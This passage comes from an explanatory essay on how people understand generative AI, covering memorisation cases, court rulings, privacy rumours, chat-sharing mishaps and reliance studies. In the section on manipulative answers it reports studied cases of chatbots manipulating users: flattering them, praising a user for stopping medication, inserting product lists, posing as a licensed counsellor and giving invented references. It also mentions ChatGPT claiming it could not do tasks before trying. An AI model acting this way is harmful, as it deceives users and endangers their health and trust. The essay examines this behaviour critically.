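Newer models copy whole pictures less often. Developers now remove many duplicates before training, and *You Don't Need All That Attention* describes exact copying as much rarer in models trained on deduplicated data. Template copying has been more persistent, because a program that looks for duplicates can miss pictures that show the same room with different art on the wall. Webster obtained template copies from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4, and at least some of the systems he tested were trained on deduplicated data. According to *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025), Stable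 Diffusion 3.5 no longer fully rebuilt a template that version 1.4 had memorised, but it still produced recognisable elements, such as a person in the same pose.

The evidence is more reassuring for ordinary pictures. In *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), researchers flagged any AI-made artwork that was closer to a training example than 99 per cent of independent human artworks in the same style were to each other. Chance alone should have produced about 25 flagged images per model. There were far fewer, and the researchers attributed all of them to coincidences of style. They conclude that such models create new images instead of repeating old ones. That is too general, because their audit checked a sample of artworks, whereas Nasr and colleagues searched for the prompts most likely to produce copies. A request for a watercolour of a harbour will almost certainly produce a new picture,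 but a generator may be able to reproduce a person's portrait that has appeared on hundreds of websites.

### Does the model contain copies?

Experts accept that models can reproduce some training pictures, but Nasr and colleagues note that technical and legal specialists are debating whether the models "contain" them. Entering Ann Graham Lotz's name produces a portrait of her from the training data, which favours the view that the model contains it, but nobody can find the portrait by inspecting the weights. A model holds only numbers, but so does an ordinary photo file, so that fact doesn't settle the question. A better argument for a difference is that the numbers in a photo file exist to reproduce one picture, while each weight in a model contributes to many.

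Two courts took up the question in November 2025 and gave answers that sound contradictory. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered Stable Diffusion. Getty, which licenses photographs, had dropped its claim about the training for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain, and had also dropped its copyright claim about the images users generated. The main remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because it had never stored the photographs.

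A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich decided a case about song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, showed that OpenAI's language models returned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The court held that the models contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the lyrics existed in the models only as probability values.

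The courts had different evidence. The Munich judges could compare the chatbot's output with nine particular texts, while Getty, in the London case, no longer relied on generated copies of particular photographs and argued about the model as a whole. The legal questions also differed, since the London case depended on a British rule about importing and distributing infringing copies. Both courts could be right about the facts, because a model can memorise a few works and learn only patterns from millions of others.

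The judgments still reflect different ideas of storage. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the 109 pictures that Nasr and colleagues recovered would probably count as copies inside Stable Diffusion, which fits poorly with the London judge's general statement that the model stores none. Neither judgment was final. In December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy, and OpenAI disagreed with the Munich ruling and could appeal.

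In the London case, Getty won a limited part of its trade mark claim because some early versions of Stable Diffusion had generated pictures with Getty's watermarks on them. Such a watermark is good evidence that the training data included watermarked pictures. To a user it also looks like a piece of a stolen photograph, but it is poor evidence of pasting, because a model trained on many pictures with the same mark can learn to draw it on a new one.

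### Consent without a collage

The students who talked of "stitched corpses" did not separate the factual question of whether a generator makes collages from the moral question of whether developers may train it on artists' work without asking. Pasting pictures together would wrong nobody if every artist had agreed and been paid. Developers who took paintings without permission could still wrong the artists, even if the generator never reproduced any part of their work. Training a model requires the developer to copy the pictures first, whatever the model retains afterwards.

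In Zhang and Li's interviews, the objection didn't depend on the collage theory. All 20 students said that AI used unauthorised works, including the 12 who thought that it learned patterns. In the Finnish survey, one artist feared that their creations would end up in the training data without permission, and others worried that anyone could now get a picture in an artist's style by putting the artist's name in a prompt. Proof that generators don't paste together existing pictures would not settle the worry about style, because a style can be imitated without copying any one picture.

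The main counterargument is that people learn from pictures too, and nobody asks a student to get permission before studying a painting in a museum. Four of the 20 students thought AI works in a similar way to a person. Others replied that teachers expect a student to develop distinct work, while AI only imitates. That reply describes the technology poorly, since most generated pictures are new. But the comparison with a student has other problems, because no student can study 160 million pictures or sell imitations to millions of customers at once. People who accept that a generator learns can therefore still disagree about whether scale and competition make its learning different from a student's.

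Whether a model copied a picture affects how strong a particular complaint is. Someone whose portrait a model reproduces has a complaint about privacy or copyright on top of any complaint about training. But a privacy complaint does not always require a copy. When Nasr and colleagues had Stable Diffusion generate a photograph of Barack Obama, he was easy to recognise, but the image did not closely match any training picture. A private person who appeared in a convincing new photograph would get little reassurance from learning that the model had not copied an old one.

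An artist who objects to training has to show that the developer used her pictures. Generated images can rarely prove this, because a resemblance may come from other pictures in the same style. A lack of resemblance doesn't rule it out either, since a model reproduces very few of the pictures it learns from.

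## How do these beliefs lead to trust, misplaced fear or complacency?

People with a folk theory of how a system works expect certain results from it and act on those expectations. Three common beliefs about chatbots show how this can go wrong.

| Belief | Expectation | Action | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It looks up exact answers" | Any quotation in the answer exists somewhere | Uses the quotation without checking it | The model may have made it up |
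| "It learns from everything at once" | Strangers could soon receive what I type | Leaves out facts that the answer depends on | The answer is worse, and the feared leak could not happen that way |
| "My input only rates the answer" | My message contains nothing worth keeping | Pastes in a whole letter, names included | The provider stores the letter and may train on it |

The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* reasoned in the first way when he relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. This is complacency, which means not checking a system because one believes it doesn't need checking. People can trust a system without being complacent. Those who use its output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong show what researchers call appropriate reliance.

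The belief in instant learning leads instead to misplaced fear. A pregnant woman who expects her messages to reach other users within minutes might ask about a drug without mentioning the pregnancy, and get advice that is wrong for her. Her fear is misplaced because a model's weights stay fixed while it answers. She could reasonably worry, though, that the provider might train a later model on the chat.

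People who think of a message as a rating tend to worry too little, as Zhang and colleagues' interviews suggested.

A belief does not determine what a person will do. A nurse who thinks that chatbots look things up may still check every dose because her job requires it, and someone who fears leaks may still type in a diagnosis because he needs the answer. Behavior can also shape belief, as when a person who already shares a lot with a chatbot adopts a theory that makes sharing seem safe. A survey that finds a belief and a habit in the same people therefore cannot show which came first, or whether something else caused both. Researchers can better test whether a belief affects behavior by running an experiment in which they change what people believe and measure how they respond.

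### Magic and the willingness to use AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it. Of 301 people the researchers asked online, 64 per cent predicted the opposite. All 36 executives they asked at a large European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about the technology.

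The researchers then gave people multiple-choice tests about AI and measured their willingness to use it ("receptivity"). In the table, a low scorer is someone who scored one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) below average. In the representative American sample, for example, each extra correct answer out of 25 was associated with a receptivity rating 0.10 points lower. The standard deviation was 4.63 answers, so a low scorer's rating would be about half a point higher than an average scorer's.

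| Participants | What they rated | Low scorers compared with average scorers |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Using a chatbot for written assignments (1 to 5) | 0.2 higher |
| 401 online workers | How often they had used AI tools in the past six months (1 to 5) | 0.2 higher |
| 1,006 Americans, a representative sample | Preferring AI to a human for five tasks (1 to 7) | 0.5 higher |
| 1,000 online participants | Interest in AI products and services (1 to 7) | 0.1 higher |
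| 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a human for 26 tasks (1 to 7) | 0.2 higher |
| 1,006 members of a consumer panel, half of them | Preferring AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities (1 to 7) | 0.4 higher |
| The other half of the panel | Preferring AI for tasks that do not (1 to 7) | 0.2 lower |

These differences are modest. In the study of past use, knowledge alone accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation between people, so a test score is a poor guide to any one person's past use. The link held when the researchers allowed for general knowledge, gender, a wish for independence and readiness to adopt new technology.

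Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries and found that people in countries with more AI expertise were less enthusiastic about AI products. This evidence is weaker because they measured expertise by things such as AI jobs and programming activity, which describe a country's specialists better than its ordinary users.

The researchers explain the link between low AI knowledge and receptivity to AI by suggesting that people who know less are more likely to see AI as magical. If a chatbot writes a funny story, someone who knows roughly how a model learns patterns from text can see how it might do this without a sense of humour, while someone who doesn't may conclude that it has one and be impressed. In the representative sample, people who scored low on AI knowledge agreed more strongly with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". But seeing AI as magical accounted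 for only about a tenth to a third of the link. In the sample of 1,000, where the researchers also measured awe, the link was much smaller, and magic and awe together could account for all of it.

The consumer panel provides better support. Half of the participants rated jobs such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, and the other half rated jobs such as checking its sources. People who knew less about AI were keener than those who knew more to have it write the opinion piece, but less keen to have it check the sources. As the theory of magic predicts, their greater enthusiasm disappeared when the task no longer seemed to need a human mind.

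But people can be impressed by AI without thinking it reliable. In the sample of 1,000, people who scored lower rated AI as less capable of tasks such as driving a car or composing a song. They were also more afraid of its effect on humanity, yet slightly more interested in using it. One person can evidently feel awe, doubt and fear about AI at the same time, and fear does not necessarily make people careful.

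The study of undergraduates came closest to measuring complacency, with a scale that ran from not using the chatbot to handing in its text unchanged. Forty-two per cent of the students failed an attention check, but excluding them did not change the result. The other studies measured what people wanted or how often they had used AI, not whether they checked its output.

Tully and colleagues measured what people knew about AI but did not try to change it, so their findings about knowledge are correlational and cannot show whether teaching people about AI would make them less keen on it. They warn companies that explaining how AI works may reduce its appeal, and suggest promoting "an aura of magic" to customers who know little, though they add that this is not an invitation to exploit those customers. A company that followed this advice would have a commercial reason to leave customers' mistaken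 theories uncorrected.

### From one good answer to the next

People also form expectations from the answers they see. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people who have seen a model answer one question predict how it will do on another. We often make such predictions about other people. Someone who can solve a college physics problem can almost certainly do school arithmetic, but we can't infer anything from this about their knowledge of Japanese literature. A model's abilities don't always go together the way a person's do.

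Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at the simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is better by any ordinary test, since it can answer everything the first can and more. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem will reasonably assume that it can do the easier ones too. If she then asks it equal numbers of each kind of question, a third of the answers she gets will be wrong. A user who correctly sees that the first model can do only arithmetic will ask it nothing else and get no wrong answers.

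An ordinary benchmark leaves this effect out because it uses the same questions for every model. Vafa and colleagues instead score a model f by adding up, over all questions x,

h(x|f) × t(x, f(x))

Here t is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and h is the fraction of the user's questions that are x. Since h depends on what the user thinks f can do, a model can score badly because it lacks abilities or because it gives users the wrong idea of them.

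To learn how people generalise from a model's answers, the researchers collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law and mathematics to puzzles designed to be hard for language models. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people changed nothing. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds and used mostly those, so the collection contains far more changes of mind than everyday use would produce.

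This part of the study is good evidence of cause because the same person gave an estimate before and after seeing an answer. The best-known result is less direct because no user in the study handed over a task and suffered the consequences. Instead, the researchers used their predictions of people's beliefs to calculate how well different models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes mattered little, larger models did better. When mistakes mattered a lot, the largest models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones because a few good answers made people too confident in them.

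The ranking is out of date because GPT-4 is now an old model, but the reasoning behind it does not depend on GPT-4. Vafa and colleagues prove that even if an imperfect model answers everything a weaker model can, there is always some way of choosing questions that makes the weaker model do better. The proof does not show how often people choose questions that way. A model that makes fewer mistakes also gives its users fewer chances to learn where it makes them. Someone who has checked fifty answers and found them all correct has good reason to stop checking, and will probably not notice if the fifty-first question is of a kind the model handles badly.

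The theory that a chatbot looks things up makes generalising from one correct answer to others seem safer than it is. A reference book that is right about one river is probably right about the next, because the same editors checked both entries. A chatbot's accuracy on a famous river is much weaker evidence of its accuracy on an obscure one, which its training text may hardly have mentioned.

### What people hear about a chatbot's motives

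An experiment has shown that the way a chatbot is described can change how much people trust it. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, had all participants talk to the same chatbot but told some that its motives were caring, some that they were manipulative, and some that it had none. Participants who perceived a caring motive found the chatbot more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

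The software was identical, so any difference between the groups must have come from the people, which makes the study stronger evidence of cause than a survey. But the comparison by perceived motive mixes the effect of the statement with people's readiness to believe it. Someone inclined to trust machines may have been more likely both to believe the chatbot was "caring" and to rate it highly.

A belief about a chatbot can also help produce the evidence for it. Pataranutaporn told MIT News that describing an AI differently changes how people behave towards it, which changes the AI's behaviour too, because it responds to what they write. Someone who expects a caring listener may write openly and warmly, and the model, which continues the text it is given, will tend to reply in the same tone. Someone who expects manipulation may write curt, suspicious messages and get stiff, defensive answers.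 Each then has a transcript that seems to confirm their theory. The researchers also warned that such descriptions could deceive people about what an AI wants or can do.

Users may draw similar conclusions from a chatbot's manners. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. An apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week, ahead of success at any kind of task. The researchers suggest that students find it rewarding when a failed exchange is put right. When ChatGPT said it could not do something before trying, this reduced later use at least as much as outright errors did.

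This is a correlation in a small group. ChatGPT usually apologises after a user has complained, so the students who received apologies may simply be those who were paying attention and were already committed to using it. Still, an apology can lead students to believe wrongly that ChatGPT has learned from its mistake, because "I'm sorry, you're right" suggests this when a person says it. A chatbot's correction normally lasts only for the current conversation, so the same mistake may return in a new chat, when the student may have stopped looking for it.

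### Strange and manipulative answers

The same answer can reassure one person and frighten another. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?* (Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, 2025), 20 people used ChatGPT 3.5 until it gave them nonsensical replies. Experienced users took these replies for errors, while novices thought the model was acting on its own.

Participants' view of ChatGPT changed abruptly. It had seemed polite and soothing, and now seemed either an unfamiliar "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humanity. They were uneasy less because of the answer's quality than because they had no ordinary explanation for it. People who think a machine has a will have reason to fear it, whereas they might just try again if they thought it was malfunctioning. With 20 interviews, the researchers could describe this pattern but not establish that expertise caused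 it, since people who are comfortable with computers may choose to study them.

Calling every odd reply an error can be a mistake too. Some fluent replies push users towards something, and users have to decide whether anyone intended this. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people 11 short scenarios, most of them based on real incidents. Each scenario included a neutral chatbot reply and a manipulative one. In one, the user asked which light colour helps with sleep, and the manipulative reply added a list of products to buy. In another, the user had stopped taking medication and felt spiritually awakened, and the manipulative reply praised this as an act of courage.

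Participants easily noticed manipulation that looked like advertising, and 31 of the 34 objected to the product list. Manipulation through praise was harder to spot. One participant found the reply about medication "heart-warming" until she compared it with the neutral version, which advised seeing a doctor, and then felt deceived. Another, who rated his knowledge of AI at one out of five, read a flattering guess at the user's IQ and said that in the user's place he would have assumed the AI was right. The interviewer also asked participants outright whether either reply felt manipulative, a cue that people at home don't get.

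When participants did see manipulation, they blamed different parties for it:

| What the chatbot did | Blamed the company | Blamed the model | Blamed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posed as a licensed counsellor | 22 | 8 | 2 |
| Gave academic references that were probably invented | 11 | 13 | 2 |

The difference makes sense if people ask whether somebody could have wanted the result. A false licence looks like something a company might allow for profit, while invented references look like a fault in the machine. For excessive flattery, six people blamed the user, and one said users "just blindly trust" the chatbot. Some could not decide. One thought the model and the company shared the blame, but the company's disclaimer put it in a "grey area".

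Shi and colleagues connect these judgments to folk theories. Some participants believed the system was trying to persuade them, some insisted it was only predicting text, and some said it had no inner life but still described it as caring or disappointed. The researchers suggest people who see an intention may lower their guard, as they would with a friend, while people who see only prediction may resist the influence but miss its subtler forms. This is plausible, but the researchers did not count how many people in each group blamed whom, and self-rated knowledge of AI was not consistently linked to noticing manipulation.

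Whom users blame affects what they do next. Someone who blames the company can complain or change provider. Someone who blames the model may see no one to complain to, and someone who blames herself may decide only to be more careful. The text-prediction theory can be particularly misleading here. A model does predict text, but a company chose the training that made some predictions more likely than others, including any reward for answers that people enjoyed. Text prediction explains how the model produced the flattery, but it doesn't excuse the company, which could have reduced it.

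### The Gmail rumour of November 2025

A largely mistaken belief about training spread quickly in November 2025. Google had been adding its AI model, Gemini, to its other products, and a lawsuit had just drawn attention to this. Insurance Journal (2025) reported on 12 November that users had filed a proposed class action in California, alleging that Google had "secretly" switched on Gemini in Gmail, its chat service and its video meetings in October, and so could collect private communications without consent.

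A week later, on 19 November, Dave Jones, who runs an electronics video blog, posted on X that Google had automatically opted Gmail users in to letting it use their messages and attachments "to train AI models". According to Tech Edt's *Google disputes claims that Gmail data is being used to train AI*, he told people to turn off Gmail's "smart features" in two places and to pass on the warning. The security company Malwarebytes published a similar story the next day. VICE (2025) traces the uproar to that story, but Jones's post was already circulating.

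Google responded on X on 21 November, saying that it had not changed anyone's settings, that the smart features had existed for years, and that it did not train Gemini on the content of Gmail (BGR, *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models*). Malwarebytes rechecked Google's documentation and corrected its story on 22 November.

Malwarebytes' *[Correction] Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power “smart features”* (2025) explains how the mistake came about. Google had rewritten the settings and displayed them in a new place, so old features looked new. The wording was vague, and "smart" suggested AI at a time when Google was adding Gemini across its products. The lawsuit made the worst reading more believable. Malwarebytes, a security company with professional reasons to read such settings closely, had reached the same conclusion as the people it was warning.

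The underlying error was to treat reading as training. Gmail's software does scan messages to filter spam, sort mail and suggest replies. When Gemini summarises an email, the email enters its context, as pasted text would. Neither process changes the model's weights. People who don't know the difference can easily conclude that an AI that reads their email also learns from it and might repeat it to somebody else.

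The corrected article still contained part of the original mistake, telling readers to turn off the features in both places "or AI training may continue". The rumour came back in 2026. PC Gamer's *Google isn't scanning your Gmail to train Gemini* mentions a viral post by Lori Greiner, an investor on the television programme *Shark Tank*, and again explains that Google does not train on people's inboxes.

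The people who followed the advice probably lost little. Turning off smart features removes conveniences such as automatic inbox sorting and limits some of the scanning that people disliked. By Kempton's standard, a mistaken theory that leads to a harmless precaution might be good enough. But the precaution could give false comfort. Google has a separate control for training on conversations with the Gemini app, and somebody who changed only the Gmail settings would have left it unchanged.

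### Unfounded fear and justified distrust

The Gmail episode involved both fear and distrust. A fear is about an event, such as people's emails becoming training data, and it is unfounded if there is no good reason to think the event happens. Distrust is about a company's conduct, and it can be reasonable even when a particular accusation is false.

In April 2026, Google again denied training Gemini on personal emails and said that Gemini in Gmail processes only what the user asks for and keeps nothing afterwards (Google, 2026). No published evidence contradicts this, so the fear that Google was feeding whole inboxes to Gemini was unfounded. However, outsiders cannot inspect Google's training data and have to rely largely on the company's word.

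The situation is less simple for people who connect Gmail to the separate Gemini app through Personal Intelligence, a feature Google launched in January 2026 that is off by default. Woodward (2026), a Google vice president, wrote in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Google does not train directly on the inbox but does train on users' prompts and the model's responses, after steps to filter or obscure personal data. Woodward had once asked Gemini for a car's license plate number, which it found in a photo. The photo would not become training data, but the conversation about it could, and only the filter would keep the number out.

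Google's support pages, as PC Gamer quotes them, state more explicitly that Gemini may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from a user's emails and files to answer questions, and that Google trains its models on these. So "Google trains on my emails" is false for an inbox that isn't connected to the Gemini app, but partly true for an email that Gemini has quoted in an answer there. A user would have to know that Gemini in Gmail and the Gemini app follow different rules, although they share a name and may both answer questions about the same message.

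Users have other reasons for distrust. Google says the smart features are off until a user turns them on, but Malwarebytes noted that some users reported finding them already on. In the May 2026 version of its privacy notice, Google says that when people turn off the setting that keeps their Gemini activity, it still uses their chats to respond to them and to protect Google and the public, sometimes with the help of human reviewers. The activity settings also do not stop Google from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services. Whether or not each exception is justified, someone who thought "off" meant nobody would look at their chats has a fair complaint about the label.

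The lawsuit's dismissal did not settle whether Google had asked for consent properly. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reports that Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case in July because the two users who sued had not shown that Gemini had harmed them. According to the legal blog Inside Class Actions (2026), the court held that people who sue must plausibly allege what an AI tool did with their data, not just what it could do. MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026) adds that the judge allowed the users to amend their claims.

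The court's distinction between what a tool could do and what it did is also a sensible test for a rumour. It is hard for ordinary users to apply, because the evidence of what happened to their data is on the company's servers. They have to decide how cautious to be based on a setting, a vague label and a denial.

Many people seem to decide that using AI is worth the worry. The Rutgers poll found that most American adults had used a major AI tool, and the great majority of respondents in a separate survey called chatbot data sensitive, so many people must be using these products despite their concerns. Some of Shi and colleagues' participants were similarly resigned to manipulation. One said of advertising in a chatbot's answers that "everyone expects this to be part of the business model".

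## Can interface design correct a mistaken belief?

Few users read a technical account of a chatbot, but all of them use its buttons, labels and answers. DeVito and colleagues found that most people drew on clues like these to form their theories of social media feeds. An interface can therefore lead people to a false theory or improve the one they have, as FeedVis did by showing people the posts Facebook had hidden.

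### Interfaces that mislead

In spring 2025 Meta released an app for its chatbot, Meta AI, that included "Discover", a public feed of users' conversations. Little more than a week later, the University of Sydney (2025) published a warning that people seemed to be posting private conversations by accident. Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) described confessions, medical details and legal problems in the feed. A reporter for 404 Media could easily connect almost all such chats to real people, because users logged in with their Instagram or Facebook accounts.

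Chats in Meta's AI app reached the public feed only if a user pressed Share and then posted them. Futurism reports that Meta explained this on its website and told users they were "in control". But some users seemed to think that the Share button saved a chat privately. On most phones, a share button opens a list of people and apps, so these users had some reason not to expect a public page. Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), a petition with more than 10,000 signatures, blamed the app's lack of clear icons and familiar cues. But journalists inferred what users believed from the embarrassing content of the chats, and some people may have posted knowingly or as a joke.

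Meta then added a warning that posted prompts were "public and visible to everyone". According to Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'*, it seemed to appear only the first time someone shared a chat. Text conversations became rarer in the feed, but this doesn't show that the warning corrected anybody's belief, because Meta may have begun to favour pictures. Mozilla reported in July that Meta had made the warning mandatory only briefly.

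ChatGPT had a clearer label, but people still made mistakes. Users who created a link to share a chat could tick a box to make the chat "discoverable", and text beside the box explained that the chat could then appear in web searches. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*, reports that Google indexed more than 4,500 shared conversations, some of them highly personal. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore* suggests that some people had got used to ticking boxes without reading the text. OpenAI removed the option, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it gave people "too many opportunities" to share things by accident (quoted in Willison, 2025).

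Someone who sends a link to a friend probably thinks of it as private between the two of them. The warning was accurate, but it was about search engines, which play no part in that belief.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave no such warning. Its share button published chats as web pages, and search engines indexed more than 370,000 of them. Two users Forbes contacted had not known their chats were public. The difference between 4,500 and 370,000 doesn't measure how much a warning helps, because Nolan does not report how many chats people shared from each product.

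Missing labels can also cause false theories. Many blind people use a screen reader, software that reads the text on a screen aloud. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of software professionals who are blind or have low vision, cites earlier findings that ChatGPT had unlabelled buttons. A11y Paradise's *AI Mental Model*, an entry in an online accessibility glossary, describes how blind users who encountered unlabelled feedback buttons came to believe that typing a correction into the chat would improve the AI's future answers.

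Sighted users can see thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons and infer that feedback goes there. If a screen reader announces only "button", typing is the obvious way to give feedback. The belief that typing a correction works is right for the current conversation, but the correction does not reach other users unless the provider later trains on the chat. The glossary gives no figures, but some sighted users share this belief, so labels alone would not remove it.

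### What would count as a correction?

A redesign can change what people believe, what they do, or only how well informed they feel. Meta could have shown users a preview of the public page before they posted, which might have given them a more accurate idea of where their chats go. It could have made them type "publish", which would have prevented most accidental posts even among people who still misunderstood the feed. A padlock icon might have made them feel safe without correcting their beliefs or preventing accidental posts.

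A study that measures one of these effects does not establish the others. Studies of chatbot answers also need to distinguish appropriate reliance from a general rise or fall in trust. If a design leads people to accept more right answers but also more wrong ones, it has raised their trust without helping them tell which answers are right.

### Teaching people how a recommender reasons

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a more accurate theory leads to better results. Sixty-two people used a music recommender over several days, and some were taught how it chose songs. Participants quickly built sound mental models of its reasoning. Those whose models improved most were significantly more likely to get the recommender to work to their satisfaction.

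This is unusually good evidence that people without special training can learn how such a system reasons. The evidence that this learning led to better results is weaker, because the researchers could assign a lesson but not how much each person learned from it. People who cared more about music may have paid closer attention to the lesson and also put more effort into adjusting the recommender.

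The study measured satisfaction, not whether people relied on the system appropriately. This omission matters less for music than for facts. Listeners can hear within seconds that a song doesn't suit them and use what they know about the system to change the next one. A person who asks a chatbot about a drug dose usually doesn't know the answer. Learning that the model predicts text gives them a good reason to check, but doesn't show them which answers are wrong.

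### What people make of privacy controls

Kwesi and colleagues studied whether people understand the controls that chatbot companies already offer. They examined 87 chatbot apps and found nine kinds of privacy and security control. Each survey participant read short descriptions of four of these controls and rated how each would change their willingness to use a chatbot for emotional support, how protected they would feel, and the help they expected from it.

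The table shows seven of the nine controls. Each figure is an odds ratio, the odds of a higher rating for that control divided by the odds for deleting a conversation, so 0.25 means a quarter of the odds. Figures of 0.71 or more did not differ significantly from 1.

| Control | Willingness to use | Sense of protection | Expected help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the account and its data | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.74 |
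| Anonymous chat | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Extra login step, such as a texted code | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| Turn memory on or off | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Training opt-out | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Local-only processing | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The researchers sometimes describe the low figures as decreases, but they are decreases only relative to deletion. The figures do not show that people would prefer a chatbot without the control.

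Local-only processing ranked lowest of the nine controls on willingness, although it can offer the strongest protection. The model runs on the user's own device, so the provider need not receive the conversation. If it doesn't, it cannot train on the conversation, show it to reviewers or hand it to a court. Thirty-three participants were confused about the control. One thought it let people continue a conversation on another device, another that it made the chatbot faster, and a third that it determined whether the AI used "cloud-based knowledge". Only 4 per cent of those who saw this control had used it for emotional conversations, compared with 46 per cent for deleting a conversation.

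Another 22 people disliked local processing because they expected a weaker chatbot. That is reasonable, since a phone or laptop can't run the largest models. Their low ratings came from a trade-off rather than a misunderstanding, so a clearer label might not have raised them.

The training opt-out had a different problem. Its description made many participants aware of a threat they had not considered, that the company might train on their conversations by default. Some were unsure what training would do with their words, and 24 who understood the control resented giving a company valuable data about their distress without compensation. The opt-out did badly on the researchers' measures, but people who learn from it that training happens have a more accurate theory than before, and it is sensible for them to feel less protected.

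Deletion was popular partly because people thought they understood it. A majority (227 people) said it was essential to be able to choose what is kept, and 116 said that privacy controls, especially deletion, would let them be more open. But deleting a chat does not undo any training already done on it, which opting out beforehand would have prevented. Someone who confides more in a chatbot because it has a delete button may feel more in control while taking a greater risk. About a third of participants (121) doubted that the controls would work as promised, including 40 who also said the controls would make them more open.

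Kwesi and colleagues recommend labels that state the outcome, such as "Your conversations never leave your device". This is a plausible improvement on "local-only processing", but they did not test such labels. Some participants misread a one-sentence definition even though it was in front of them. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more comprehension checks, so misunderstanding may be more common outside the study. Participants rated imaginary chatbots, so the study measured trust and stated intentions, not whether anyone would choose better settings.

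Thirty-five people worried that a control for sharing chats could expose them by accident, and one would have felt better if the chatbot had no such feature. Their fear is well founded, given the episodes at Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A company can sometimes protect people better by removing a feature than by explaining it.

### Panels that show stored notes

Some chatbots have a memory panel where users can read and delete notes that the product stores about them and otherwise uses out of sight. A user who believes that closing a chat erases everything could open the panel, find a note from last month and see that the belief is wrong.

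But people with that belief are the least likely to open it. Those who do may be surprised, because in the histories that Zaman and Hoque analysed, ChatGPT itself usually selected what to save.

A panel can also mislead by leaving things out. A user who empties the list may conclude that the company has kept nothing, although it still has the chat log. A newspaper columnist found one such gap in the Meta AI app (Independent on Saturday, 2025). When the columnist tried to delete some memories, they got a warning that the original chat was still in the history and that Meta AI could still use it. The columnist then had to find and delete that chat too, although the app also had a setting that erased everything.

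The warning was well timed because it appeared just as the user acted on the false belief that deleting the note was enough. A help page with the same information would have reached only people who already suspected a problem. Meta could also have offered to delete the chat and the note together, which would have protected users who did not read the warning.

It is uncertain whether panels like this give people a better theory that lasts. Kwesi and colleagues asked about a memory switch rather than a panel. Participants thought a chatbot with the switch would be about as helpful as one that let them delete conversations, but they felt much less protected by it. In their comments, 114 people valued a chatbot's ability to remember, and one compared using a chatbot without memory to starting over with a new therapist every time. These answers explain why many people would leave memory on, but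 we can't tell from them whether people know what the product has stored, or whether reading the notes would change their minds. To find out, researchers could use a study like Eslami's to ask users what they think a chatbot has stored about them, open the panel with them, and ask again some months later.

### Sources and contradictions

Designers can also put cues in the answers, where users are already looking. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested two such cues, explanations and links to sources. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They chose questions with two possible answers that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.

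For each question, participants saw one prepared answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct.

| What came with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
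| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, so they raised trust without improving appropriate reliance. Sources helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. No other addition clearly helped people reject wrong answers, but even with sources, more than two-thirds of participants' answers agreed with Theta when it was wrong.

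The best design depends on how often the chatbot is right. Theta was right 50 per cent of the time, far less often than a current chatbot would be on such questions. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90 per cent of the time, the table's figures imply that they would answer 69.2 per cent of questions correctly with sources alone and 74.2 per cent with sources and explanations. The second design would produce better results overall, but people would be more likely to accept the chatbot's remaining mistakes. That trade-off would not be worthwhile if one of those mistakes concerned a drug dose. The calculation assumes that people would check as often as before, but they might well check less if the chatbot were usually right.

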